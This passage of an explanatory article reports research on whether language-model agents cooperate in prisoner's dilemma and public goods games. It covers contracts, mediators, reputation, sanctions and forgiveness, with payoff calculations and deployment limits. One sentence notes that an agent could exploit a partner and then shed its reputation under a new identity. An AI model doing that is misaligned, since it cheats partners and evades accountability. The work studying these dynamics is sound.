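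Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who move to whichever model earns more. With no rule, cooperation almost disappeared, much as it did in the simulated populations of users who copied each other's assistants. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same switching raised cooperation to between 99% and 100% of the possible gain, because cooperative models earned more under these rules.

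Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts, but none of these rules guarantees it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium too. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

### How a contract changes the game

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays a penalty of 2.5 points to an outside body. Their payoffs become:

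| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does. The penalty must exceed 2, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. If both players cooperate in response, neither pays the penalty, so the contract avoids the waste that fines caused in the orchard.

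If a player defects anyway, the cooperator's payoff depends on who receives the penalty. The cooperator gets 0 if the penalty goes to the outside body, but if it goes to the cooperator, as in *CoopEval*, both players get 2.5. The threshold is 2 in either case.

A selfish player won't sign a contract with an agent that cooperates whether or not the player signs, since the player gets 5 by exploiting the agent and only 3 by honouring the contract. The player will sign only if the agent would defect without a contract, which would leave them both with 1. Even a well-designed contract therefore requires the agent to be willing to withhold cooperation.

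Enforcement also has to be fairly reliable. If the outside body catches only half of all defections, the penalty must be above 4. If it catches nine in ten but also penalises one honest player in ten by mistake, the penalty must be above 2.5. At a penalty of 3, two honest players each lose an average of 0.3 points per round to these mistakes.

A contract can also hurt the more generous party. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its result varied widely between runs and improved once the population shifted towards stronger models.

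### Mediators and reputations

A mediator can achieve cooperation without payments. Its published plan might be to cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, and to defect for a player who does so alone. If both use the mediator, each gets 3 points. If one stays out and defects, each gets 1. A player who uses the mediator instead of defecting therefore loses nothing if the other player defects, and gains 2 points if the other player uses it too.

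In *CoopEval*, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. One good proposal was often enough to get all the models to take part. Mediation did worse than contracts at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't always let the mediator decide for them.

In principle, reputation lets an agent refuse to help known free riders even if it will never meet them again. But a defection can look the same whether the player was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a cheat. The extended records contained enough information to distinguish the two, but the models cooperated less when they had it, perhaps because they handled long histories badly.

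The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. An agent that can return under a new name would therefore benefit from exploiting its partner and then discarding its record. False reports are also a problem, because everyone else has to judge correctly who was at fault in any dispute between two players.

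### The costs of sanctions and retaliation

Sanctions can deter free riding, but someone has to pay to impose them. In the five-player public goods game, a free rider saves 4 units by giving nothing, so a fine of 5 makes giving worthwhile. Suppose the fine costs 1 unit to impose and makes the free rider give all 10 units in the next round, which returns 6 units to every player. The punisher gains 5 units and the other three players gain 6, so each would rather leave the fining to someone else. In a group of 64 with the same multiplier, each member would get back only about half a unit, which is less than the cost of imposing the fine, so nobody would gain by doing it.

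Sanctions can use up more resources than they save. Agents running on o3-mini, for example, ended up with less than if they had neither given nor punished. Anyone who can fine free riders can usually also fine cooperators.

Retaliation is easier to organise but may punish an honest partner for a mistake, and some forgiveness reduces this damage. In a long prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects once gains 2 points and then loses 3 if the agent retaliates. The agent can therefore forgive up to one defection in three; forgiving more would make deliberate defection profitable. If both players forgive one in three, a slip leads to two retaliations on average, instead of the endless series that strict tit-for-tat can produce.

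### What open deployment may lack

In these experiments, researchers controlled who met whom, recorded every move and enforced every agreement. Agents that work for strangers on the open internet may have none of this:

| Remedy | What it requires | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting others' payoffs | Partners with similar training | Other developers choose their own rewards |
| Penalising inequality | Knowledge of what others earn | Payoffs are often private |
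| Opponent shaping | Partners' rewards during training, and repeated meetings afterwards | Companies may not share this data, and agents may meet only once |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate records | A new account may cost almost nothing |
| Sanctions | A way to single out free riders | Users may see only the group's total |
| Mediation | A third party that both sides trust to act for them | Rival companies may not accept the same one |
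| Contracts | Monitoring, transferable payments and enforcement | The other party may be anonymous or beyond a court's reach |

Piche and colleagues mention that in 2025, programs gathering data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline. A program that slowed its downloads would have left more capacity for its rivals. It would have had no agreement with them and perhaps no way to identify them, so it could not have retaliated or offered a contract.

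A simpler option is for the owner of a shared resource to divide it among the agents. If an organisation gives each of its agents a separate daily allowance of credits, the others can't spend what a restrained agent leaves unused, so that agent can finish its own work later in the day. The drawback is that some credits may go to waste while another agent with more urgent work has run out.
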